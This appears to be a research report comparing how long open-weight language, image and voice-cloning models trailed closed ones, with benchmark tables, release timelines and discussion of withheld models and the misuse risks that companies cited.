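Evidence from actual work also suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they and their coworkers preferred Fable for daily use, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough, but the closed ones did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open ones struggled even with those. Epoch AI also found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

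### Other reasons the estimates disagree

Researchers can also disagree about when an open model has matched the same closed one. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, counting from the release of o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still 12 points behind o1-preview on their tests, and they didn't count the gap as closed until DeepSeek updated R1 in May. The lag behind o1-preview is therefore 4.3 months by the first count and 8.5 months by the second.

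Part of the reason is the rule in step 2 of the method. It finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, so the closed model may still be better. Cloutier and colleagues waited until the open model had caught up on their composite score. Their rule is closer to what a developer needs to judge how long a withheld model will stay scarce.

Gaps in score can give a different impression from lags in time. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, in Business Standard, reports Mozilla's figures for the gap in scores. Closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, before the lead widened to 3.3 points in 2026. Yet yaroslavvb found the longest lag of all in December 2024, when Mozilla found almost no difference in scores. The two used different tests, but they could both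 be right even on the same test, because when the best closed score has barely moved for a year, an open model half a point behind can still take many months to catch up.

The scale may also change. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 30, 2026) lists the best open models at 54 points on the company's Intelligence Index and the best closed one at 60. By June 17 the best open model had 51. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests that make up the index, as it does from time to time, so the scores from the two dates can't be compared directly. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

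### Months before the release

Nearly all of these estimates count from the closed model's public release, but the company had the model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Counted from the end of training, GPT-4's lead over open models was about 23 months instead of 16. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper about nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and Cottier thinks the waiting slowed others down.

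Open developers also hold models internally before publishing them, so adding OpenAI's 218 days to the measured lag would overstate how far behind Meta's researchers were when Llama 3.1 405B finished training.

### From a data center to a gaming card

Most of the estimates above measure the lag only until the weights become available, even if few people can run them. Mozilla measured how much ability is lost on smaller machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes. Even Thinking Machines' much smaller open model, Inkling-Small, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory in its compressed form. That fits on one data-center chip but is far more than a gaming card has.

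Open models that fit on a single gaming card trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 12 months, according to an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that is still the best available. That lag includes the wait for any comparable open model and the further wait for one small enough to fit on the card. Open-weight models of any size lagged by about three months in 2025, so home users waited roughly three to nine months longer than people with a data center. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement for the much larger models of 2026.

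Renting avoids that extra wait and can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models.

### The estimates side by side

The lags in this table start when the closed model became publicly available, except for GPT-3's, which starts with its announcement.

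| Estimate | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2022 | GPT-3 to OPT-175B, within about 2% on 14 benchmarks | 23 months |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B | About 16 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Closed frontier to models that run on a gaming card | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
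| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Tests of programming, research and office work | 4.8–6 months |
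| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

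## How long did closed image generators stay scarce?

Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, came out four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 and five weeks before OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone. In one test, people found the two models' fakes about equally hard to spot, but DALL·E 2 followed instructions better than any open model for at least 15 months. In 2025, developers of open models took at most about six months to match the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT Image 2 in April 2026, and no open model had matched it by late November.

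### DALL·E and DALL·E Mini

OpenAI announced its first image generator, DALL·E, on January 5, 2021. It was a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that turned captions into pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the model tended to mix up colors when a caption mentioned several objects, and rewording a caption could spoil the result. The company published samples, mostly the best 32 of every 512 images as ranked by another of its models. But it gave the public no access to DALL·E (The Algorithmic Bridge, *DALL·E Mini Won*), so outsiders couldn't measure how good a typical image was.

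In July 2021 Boris Dayma, a machine learning researcher, and several collaborators built an open imitation of DALL·E called DALL·E Mini. It was 27 times smaller than DALL·E and was trained on 15 million captioned images, compared with OpenAI's 250 million. The developers acknowledged in Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained* that DALL·E's images were still much better. Their model drew people badly, and its animals usually looked unrealistic.

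The first DALL·E stayed scarce for about six months if any open imitation counts, and for longer if the imitation had to match its quality. It's unclear exactly when an open model did so, but the latest plausible date is August 22, 2022, when Stable Diffusion came close to the better DALL·E 2.

### DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI admitted people to DALL·E 2 gradually, and two competitors announced models of their own in the meantime.

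| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI announces DALL·E 2, with access for 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| May 18 | OpenAI starts admitting up to 1,000 more people a week |
| May 23 | Google announces Imagen but releases neither code nor a demo |
| July 20 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from its waitlist |
| August 10 | Stability AI offers Stable Diffusion's weights to about 1,000 researchers |
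| August 22 | Stability AI publishes the weights for everyone |
| September 28 | OpenAI removes the waitlist |
| November 3 | OpenAI opens an API for DALL·E 2 |

Google was the most cautious of the three. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) warned that people could use a model like Imagen for harassment and misinformation. They also worried about its training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin, and it drew people less convincingly than other subjects.

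Three months later, Stability AI published a model trained on a larger collection from the same organization. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the university group that helped develop the model, warns that this collection also contains adult material and that nobody should build the model into a product without further safeguards.

More than 10,000 people tested Stable Diffusion on Stability AI's servers before researchers got the weights. Stability AI released the model to the public only 12 days after offering it to researchers, according to ActuIA. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming cards had, so home users could run it on the day it came out. With language models, home users have often waited months longer than people with a data center.

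This table gives the lags for the first wave of image generators, counted to the release of public weights.

| Closed model | Open model | From the announcement | From general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | DALL·E Mini, which was much worse | About 6 months | OpenAI never opened it |
| DALL·E | Stable Diffusion | 594 days | OpenAI never opened it |
| DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion | 138 days | −37 days |
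| Imagen | Stable Diffusion, probably worse | 91 days | Google had not opened it |

The negative figure means the open weights came first. Someone still on OpenAI's waitlist in late August could download Stable Diffusion instead.

### How close was Stable Diffusion?

Researchers at the time usually compared image generators by their Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, they ran thousands of generated images and thousands of real photographs through a network trained to recognize objects, then compared the average and spread of the features it detected in each set. A lower score means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, Saharia and colleagues reported scores of 17.89 for DALL·E, 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and 7.27 for Imagen.

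FID scores can't show whether Stable Diffusion had caught up. Saharia and colleagues published their scores before Stable Diffusion came out, and CompVis tested it under different conditions without optimizing for FID. FID also agrees only loosely with human judgment. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, compared 26 models and found a correlation of 0.59 between FID and people's ratings of realism, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

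Three groups asked people to judge images. *TeTIm-Eval* (Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti, 2022) showed 183 people a caption with a real image and a generated one, and asked which was real. *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues, 2022) had twenty graduate students rate images from both models on three kinds of task. Lee and colleagues calculated how often each model beat another chosen at random.

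| Test | Stable Diffusion | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who correctly picked the real image (lower is better) | 62% | 63% |
| Rating for drawing the right number of objects | 54.4% | 65.7% |
| Rating for faces | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Rating for shapes | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| Win rate for matching the prompt | 69% | 97% |
| Win rate for image quality | 88% | 100% |

The first row is a tie, because Galatolo and colleagues collected about 1,000 answers per model and a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. People picked the real image over DALL·E Mini's 71% of the time, which shows how much open models had improved in a year.

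DALL·E 2 was clearly better than Stable Diffusion at following a prompt. CompVis acknowledges that Stable Diffusion couldn't produce legible text and struggled with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Stable Diffusion also drew faces less reliably, which mattered for misuse because a fake photograph of a real person needs a convincing face.

The lag behind DALL·E 2 was therefore four and a half months if a comparable model only has to fool people about as often. The lag was much longer if it must also follow prompts equally well. Lee and colleagues tested the models accessible in July 2023, 15 months after OpenAI's announcement, and DALL·E 2 still had the highest score for matching the prompt. The open model Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 was fairly close, with a win rate of 85%. Its developer made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on photographs, so part of the catching up happened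 after Stable Diffusion's release and outside Stability AI.

Imagen's lead is harder to estimate because Galatolo and colleagues had no access to the model and left it out of their test. Google's own raters preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2 on 200 demanding prompts. Stable Diffusion followed prompts less well than DALL·E 2, so it probably hadn't matched Imagen either, which would make 91 days too short an estimate of Imagen's lead.

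### Did open weights change OpenAI's policy?

While DALL·E Mini images were spreading online in 2022, OpenAI hadn't yet decided whether to make DALL·E 2 generally available, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. OpenAI began inviting a million people in July, removed the waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release, and opened the API 36 days after that, all while keeping the weights private.

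When OpenAI removed the DALL·E waitlist, it said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that it had learned from real use, made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and developed new ways to detect and stop misuse. It did not give competition as a reason, and the post doesn't mention Stable Diffusion or any other open model. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had listed other developers' progress among the things it considered before releasing a larger GPT-2.

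OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) describes several safety changes the company had made by July. It rejected uploads of realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures, and it had removed the most explicit images from the training data.

Competition may also have led OpenAI to end DALL·E 2's waitlist sooner, though nothing OpenAI published confirms this. By August 10, Stable Diffusion's testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. DALL·E 2's users were making just over 2 million a day in late September. OpenAI almost certainly knew about a rival of that size, and a waitlist protected much less once people had an alternative. But OpenAI had started its large expansion a month before Stable Diffusion's weights became public, so their release can't have caused all of it.

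### Catching up with GPT-4o

By 2025 most comparisons of image generators relied on blind votes. A website shows people two images made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings. Voters choose a model with a 100-point lead over its rival about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76% of the time.

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT users in March 2025. It led Artificial Analysis' ranking in June with 1,166 points, according to DOCMA's *KI-Bilderkrieg* (2025). In September the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0, which led the ranking on another voting site, LMArena, for a time. Open-weight models therefore lagged GPT-4o by at most about six months.

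WaveSpeedAI's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* (2026) shows that GPT-4o's generator had dropped out of LMArena's top nine by December 16. HunyuanImage was still in the top nine, with 1,152 points in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). That put it level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original "Nano Banana", which had 1,155 points and had come out only a month earlier. But Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Image had 1,235 points, and OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1.5 had 1,264.

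### The gap in 2026

OpenAI released GPT Image 2 on April 21, 2026. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that the model led the same voting site, by then called Arena, by more than 240 points, the largest lead in the site's history. The model plans where objects and words go before drawing.

Open models got close to Google's next generator but not to OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* put the best open model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, 25 points behind Google's Nano Banana 2 and 109 behind GPT Image 2. In September Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1, which beat Nano Banana 2 on Alibaba's own benchmark. Arena voters preferred Google's model, which was rated 1,260 to Qwen's 1,228, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. With that gap, voters would choose Qwen about 45% of the time.

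In the latest ratings, from November 29, 2026, Arena (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst 1,422 points in its art category. Qwen Image 2.1, the best open model, was about 200 points behind, so voters would choose OpenAI's model over it roughly three times out of four. Qwen's score was 86% of OpenAI's, but that percentage understates the gap because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

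| Date | Ratings | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Artificial Analysis | Recraft V3, 1,161 | FLUX.1 [dev], 1,088 | 73 |
| December 2025 | LMArena | GPT Image 1.5, 1,264 | HunyuanImage 3.0, 1,152 | 112 |
| By September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | GPT Image 2, 1,339 | Cosmos3-Super, 1,230 | 109 |
| September 2026 | Arena | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1,423 | Qwen Image 2.1, 1,228 | 195 |
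| November 2026 | Arena, art only | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1,422 | Qwen Image 2.1, about 1,220 | About 200 |

(The figures for 2024 are from Punto Informatico's *La classifica dei migliori generatori di immagini AI* (2024).)

Only the gaps are worth comparing between rows, and only roughly. GPT Image 2's rating on Artificial Analysis later fell from 1,339 to 1,171, far more than new competition could plausibly explain, so the site probably changed its scale. But the gap on Arena grew by about 80 points between December 2025 and September 2026, which is probably too much to be just an artifact of the method.

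GPT Image 2 led every rival on Arena by more than 240 points in April, though a rating lead doesn't translate directly into months. In September, Qwen Image 2.1 was still slightly behind Nano Banana 2, one of those rivals, and Qwen remained the best open model in the November ratings. Open models had therefore almost certainly failed to match GPT Image 2 for at least 222 days, or more than seven months, which is already longer than the lag behind GPT-4o.

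Open models can be ahead on narrower measures. Rendering legible text was one of Stable Diffusion's worst weaknesses, but *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that GLM-Image, an open model from Z.ai, did it better than open and closed competitors. A developer worried about forged documents would care more about that result than about the overall ratings.

Some of the best open models still run on home computers. Qwen Image 2.1's image generator has only 7 billion parameters and fits on older gaming cards. HunyuanImage 3.0, with 80 billion, is too large for most of those cards.

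### Misuse after open release

People have used Stable Diffusion and modified versions of it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some people expected this. Four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures. Stability AI included a safety classifier to remove unwanted images, but users could adjust it.

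It is much harder to say how much of the abuse happened because the weights were open. The developer of a hosted model can at least count violations. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Users had made just over 3 million images by then, so there were at most about 450 confirmed cases. OpenAI had chosen most of these early users itself, and the count covers only what its filters caught. Stable Diffusion has no equivalent figure because no one sees all of its output, and it is often unclear which model produced an abusive image found online.

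The risk also depends on more than whether a model's weights are open. When Lee and colleagues gave the models harmless-sounding prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Stable Diffusion produced such images more than 10% of the time and DALL·E Mini less than 1%, although both had open weights. DALL·E Mini was also too poor at drawing people to be much use for impersonating them. Closed products can be permissive too. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) notes that xAI's hosted Grok has a "Spicy" mode for suggestive content that other companies' tools block by default. So abusers would still have had some options if every developer had kept its weights private, though a host can close an account or change a filter.

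Open release probably added to the abuse, because it gave people a capable model they could fine-tune on a particular person's photographs and run without anyone refusing the request. It also made mistakes hard to correct. In tests by Lee and colleagues, version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion did worse than every other model at avoiding inappropriate images, while the base model of version 2 did better than 88% of them. But publishing a safer version didn't remove the copies of older versions. Hugging Face still hosts version 1.1 and has counted about 69,000 downloads of it in a single month, though many of those are probably automated or harmless.

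## Which speech models were withheld, and how soon did open ones follow?

In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI announced but withheld five models that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. A programmer wrote open code for the first, Microsoft's VALL-E, within about two weeks of its announcement. Open code can fall far short of a working voice cloner, however, as the VALL-E copies did. By the time the companies announced the last three models, similar open ones already existed. In 2025 Microsoft released another speech model, VibeVoice, and then tried to withdraw it.

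### How zero-shot voice cloning works

Zero-shot voice cloning means imitating a voice from a few seconds of audio, with no further training on that speaker. A program called a codec first turns the recording into a sequence of codes, much as a language model's software splits text into units. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Voicebox* that VALL-E's codec divides each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes each, so a three-second recording becomes 1,800 codes. The model receives these codes with the new text and continues the sequence as if the same person had kept talking. The codec then turns the new codes back into sound. The voice carries over because the speaker rarely changes partway through a training recording, so the likeliest continuation is in the same voice. Some newer models use continuous codes, which can take any numerical value rather than one from a fixed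 list. These can be much more compact. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *VIBEVOICE Technical Report* that VibeVoice needs only 7.5 of them per second.

### VALL-E

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech, hundreds of times more than earlier systems used. From a three-second recording of someone not in its training data, it could reproduce the voice and often the speaker's emotion and the background sound.

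Microsoft did not release VALL-E. The company's *VALL-E Family* page presents the model only as a research demonstration and warns that people could use it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification, but doesn't give this as the reason for withholding it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in June that Microsoft had kept VALL-E private because of the potential for misuse.

The paper described VALL-E in enough detail for others to copy it. One network goes through the frames in order and predicts each frame's first code, which carries the most information. A second network predicts the remaining seven. The files in enhuiz's *VALL-E* (2023), an unofficial version on GitHub, date from January 12 to 15. The paper came out that same month, so an open copy of the method followed within two weeks.

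That copy couldn't clone anyone's voice when it came out. According to the instructions preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *VALL-E* page, the only example had been fitted to a single recording and was "not usable", and a trained model was still to come. Until then, users had to find a large collection of speech and train the model themselves. Li (2023), in *VALL-E*, published another open version, with scripts for preparing the data and training on it.

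In 2024, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens, of Leiden University and the company Daisys AI, tried to replicate VALL-E on a small budget. They made the second network smaller and used 221 hours of clean speech in two languages, about 1/270 of what Microsoft used. They describe the resulting speech as high quality and put samples online for comparison with Microsoft's. But *VALL-E Revisited* reports no benchmark scores or listening tests, and the samples are weak evidence because developers can choose the best ones.

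The group also ran into several problems that the original paper had not prepared them for:

- The second network became unstable when they trained it at reduced numerical precision.
- The speech was unintelligible unless they applied the same mask, which hides parts of the sequence from the model, during both training and use.
- Some settings made the model speak slowly, with frequent pauses.
- The usual accuracy scores were a poor guide to whether the model was learning, so they had to invent another measure.

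Whether a copy of a model works can depend on details that take up a line of code or that a paper leaves out, as with Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2.

Bozik and colleagues cite a paper from June 2024, so they finished at least 17 months after Microsoft announced VALL-E. Others may well have trained a good copy of VALL-E sooner, or matched it with a different method. Still, the release date of the first open code is a poor guide to when someone without machine learning skills could have used a comparable model.

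### Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox on June 16, 2023, five months after VALL-E. Voicebox could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio and, in Meta's tests, made fewer word errors than VALL-E.

Meta's researchers trained Voicebox by hiding part of a recording and having the model reconstruct it from the sound on either side and a full transcript. To clone a voice, a user supplies a short recording followed by a gap, and a transcript that covers both. The model fills the gap with random noise and turns that noise into speech in a few steps, using a technique called flow matching. It processes all the frames at once, which makes it up to 20 times faster than VALL-E, and it uses a continuous representation of sound instead of codes from a fixed list.

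Because Voicebox can fill gaps in a recording, it is also useful for editing. It can replace a misspoken word without anyone having to record the sentence again. Someone could use the same function to change a word in a genuine recording of a politician, which might be harder to detect than a fully synthetic speech.

Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) gives the "potential risks of misuse" as the reason for withholding both the model and its code. The Independent noted that Meta did not point to specific harms. Meta did publish audio samples, a paper explaining the method, and details of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Meta doesn't seem to have released Voicebox since. The announcement still described the model as unavailable in August 2026, though that alone is weak evidence because companies seldom update old announcements.

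The first open copy of Voicebox's method is harder to date than the first open copy of VALL-E's. F5-TTS, an open model that Peng and colleagues cite, also uses flow matching to generate speech. It came out in October 2024, about 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox. Somebody may have published working code earlier, so the gap was at most about 16 months.

### BASE TTS

In February 2024, Amazon announced BASE TTS, the largest speech synthesis model its developers knew of, with about a billion parameters and 100,000 hours of speech in its training data. In *BASE TTS*, Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) say that the model could mimic a speaker from a few seconds of audio and might give a voice to people who had lost theirs. They withheld it as a precaution because people could misuse the same ability.

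The basic method was open before VALL-E or BASE TTS appeared. Łajszczak and colleagues credit TortoiseTTS, a 2022 model with public weights, as the first to treat speech synthesis as predicting the next code in a sequence. Amazon compared BASE TTS with Tortoise and two other open models. Listeners found BASE TTS more natural than Tortoise, although Tortoise was fairly close.

Amazon's own contributions were speech codes that mostly record what someone says and how they say it, and a separate decoder that supplies the speaker's identity. The decoder was fast enough to begin playing speech after a tenth of a second. It isn't clear whether anyone has published an open copy of either.

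The paper also gave other developers a good idea of how much data they would need. Łajszczak and colleagues trained BASE TTS in three sizes and had people rate, from 0 to 100, how natural each sounded on difficult sentences.

| Version | Training data | Male voice | Female voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 hours | 61.5 | 68.1 |
| Medium | 10,000 hours | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| Large | 100,000 hours | 72.2 | 72.3 |

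The last step used ten times as much data and more than twice as many parameters, but it improved the male voice only slightly and made no reliable difference to the female one. These are results for only two voices, but they suggest that someone copying the model could get most of its naturalness with a tenth of Amazon's data. That matters because outside researchers had no access to Amazon's collection, as Bozik and colleagues point out.

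### VALL-E 2

Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in 2024 and described it as the first zero-shot model to reach "human parity". This meant only that, on two standard collections of recordings, the model's speech scored better than the real recordings for clarity, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. On its *VALL-E Family* page about the model, Microsoft cautions that the conclusion rests on those two collections alone.

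VALL-E could get stuck in a loop and repeat a sound indefinitely, so VALL-E 2 accounts for recent repetition when it chooses the next code. To show the difference, Microsoft had both versions read sentences full of repeated words, including one with the phrase "curiously climbed curious curious climbers". VALL-E 2 can also process the codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up the model.

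Microsoft calls VALL-E 2 purely a research project and repeats its earlier warning about impersonation and voice identification. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* reports that Microsoft withheld the model because of the risk of misuse. The model is still private, and in July 2026 Microsoft still stated on its page that it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product or give the public access.

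By 2024 anyone could add the two improvements, which Microsoft had described publicly, to the open VALL-E code. It's unclear who did so first, or whether any open copy reached the same quality.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI had its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, for more than a year before announcing it. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) describes most of the early steps in this timeline.

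| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Built Voice Engine and tested it internally |
| Summer 2023 | Began showing it to senior policymakers |
| September 2023 | Used it for ChatGPT's voices, based on recordings of chosen actors |
| November 2023 | Offered developers six preset voices through an API |
| Late 2023 | Let a few partners create custom voices |
| March 29, 2024 | Announced voice cloning, but kept it to those partners |
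| December 2025 | Announced broader access to custom voices for eligible customers |

OpenAI staged the release of Voice Engine by function. Millions of people could hear it in ChatGPT from 2023, but almost nobody outside the company could choose whose voice it imitated. A developer can enforce that restriction only while it hosts the model, because anyone with the weights could use them to imitate the voice in any recording.

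Voice Engine needed a 15-second recording and its transcript. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that the company was holding back a wide release because imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. OpenAI's partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it. One partner, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

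According to BGR, TechCrunch found that OpenAI had planned to open the feature to 100 developers on March 7, 2024, under the name Custom Voices, and had already set prices. It postponed the launch and announced the feature later that month without letting anyone sign up.

OpenAI now sells voice cloning, but only to some customers. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced wider access but limited it to "eligible customers", and that limit still applied in October 2026. Customers must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and then a sample in the same voice. OpenAI said in 2024 that any broad release should include this kind of check. Its current documentation doesn't mention Voice Engine, so newer models may have replaced it.

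### What was left for OpenAI to delay?

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, people could already download several voice-cloning models. XTTS-v2, from the startup Coqui, and OpenVoice, from the startup MyShell, had both come out within the previous five months. The three open models Amazon had tested were older. One of them, YourTTS, dates from a December 2021 paper. Coqui's software library offered the weights of YourTTS and XTTS-v1, which could clone a voice across 13 languages.

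People could also clone voices without installing anything. Fortune (2024) reported that several startups already sold voice cloning, some to the general public. It also reported that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden just before the state's primary. Whoever made those calls did so without access to Voice Engine's cloning feature.

Withholding Voice Engine could therefore do little to delay voice cloning itself. It could still delay better cloning if Voice Engine was more convincing or easier to use than the alternatives. OpenAI published samples but no test scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how large any advantage was. OpenAI could also have brought cloning to far more people than the startups did, since ChatGPT and its API already had an enormous number of users. Some of them would probably have tried a cloning button in an app they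 already used but would never have looked for a separate tool. The delay was probably most useful against misuse by these casual users and of very little use against organized fraud.

Withholding OpenAI's model also delayed people with good reasons to clone a voice, such as patients losing their speech. They could turn to the same open models and startups, where OpenAI's consent rules and monitoring did not apply. Some rivals have since made cloning more widely available. By May 2026, xAI let customers create a voice in its web console from a clip of up to 120 seconds.

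### VibeVoice

Microsoft was still withholding VALL-E 2 when it published VibeVoice in August 2025. VibeVoice could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers, imitating each from a recording. Peng and colleagues warned in the VibeVoice report that people could use such speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, so Microsoft knew about the risk before the release.

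According to *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers copies of the weights, Microsoft added an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio, and it logged requests to look for patterns of abuse. The page describes all three safeguards as part of the weights, but the logging can't be, because it works only on a hosted model.

Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice over misuse but did not say what people had done with it. According to the maintainers of a community copy of Microsoft's repository, the code and models disappeared on September 4, and the repository returned a day later without the code. That would explain why Microsoft's notice is dated September 5.

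In its original notice, which survives in a copy of the repository (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft said it had disabled the project until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". That condition could not be met for weights that people had already downloaded, and the current notice omits it.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. VibeVoice came in two sizes. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks the larger model's weights as disabled but still links to the smaller model's. The smaller model can also clone voices, though its output resembled the reference speaker less closely in Microsoft's tests.

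Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT license, which lets people copy, change and redistribute it, so the surviving copies of the larger model were legal and easy to make. In August 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* still offered the larger model in a format that works with widely used software. The community repository has also added code, missing from Microsoft's, for fine-tuning the model on a new voice or language. Its demo lets users turn voice cloning off but doesn't require them to.

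Microsoft was more careful with its next release, VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model for real-time speech published in December 2025. It comes with a set of ready-made voices, and the community maintainers note that Microsoft removed the parts needed to clone a new voice. This is similar to OpenAI's approach with its preset voices, but stricter in one respect, because the download doesn't include the missing parts. Users therefore can't simply switch cloning back on, though they could still try to train the ability back in.

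### From announcement to open copy

The table gives the time from each model's public announcement to the first known open version of its method. It doesn't show when an open model first sounded as good as the withheld one, which could be much later. VibeVoice is not in the table because its developer published the weights on the first day.

| Withheld model | Announced | Reason for withholding | First open copy of the method | Months elapsed |
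|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Microsoft warned of impersonation but gave no explicit reason | enhuiz's code, January 2023 (Tortoise had used the general approach in 2022) | Less than 1 |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Potential misuse | F5-TTS, October 2024, unless someone published code earlier | At most 16 |
| BASE TTS | February 2024 | Potential misuse of voice cloning | Tortoise, 2022, without Amazon's new codes and decoder | 0, already open |
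| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Potential misuse, especially in an election year | Unclear, because OpenAI published few details; other open cloning models already existed | Unknown |
| VALL-E 2 | 2024 | Microsoft called it a research project and warned of impersonation | The VALL-E code from January 2023, without the two improvements | 0 for the basic method, unknown for the improvements |

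## By how long do open speech models trail closed ones?

About four months after ByteDance announced its closed model Seed-TTS, an open model could speak English more clearly. Open models took up to two years to imitate a particular speaker as closely as Seed-TTS did. In June 2026, listeners would still have chosen the best closed model over the best open one about 65% of the time. The typical lag of a few months for text and images holds for clear speech, but not for close imitation. But a clone can fool someone without a record score, so convincing open clones probably arrived well before two years had passed.

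### How Seed-TTS-Eval works

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced Seed-TTS on June 4, 2024, along with Seed-TTS-Eval, a test that speech researchers now use widely. According to *Seed-TTS* (2024), the test has 1,000 English samples from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and 2,000 Mandarin samples from the DiDiSpeech collection.

Each sample contains two recordings of the same person saying different things. The model gets the first recording, which lasts 3 to 20 seconds, and has to read the text of the second in that person's voice. Testers can also score the real person's recording of the same text.

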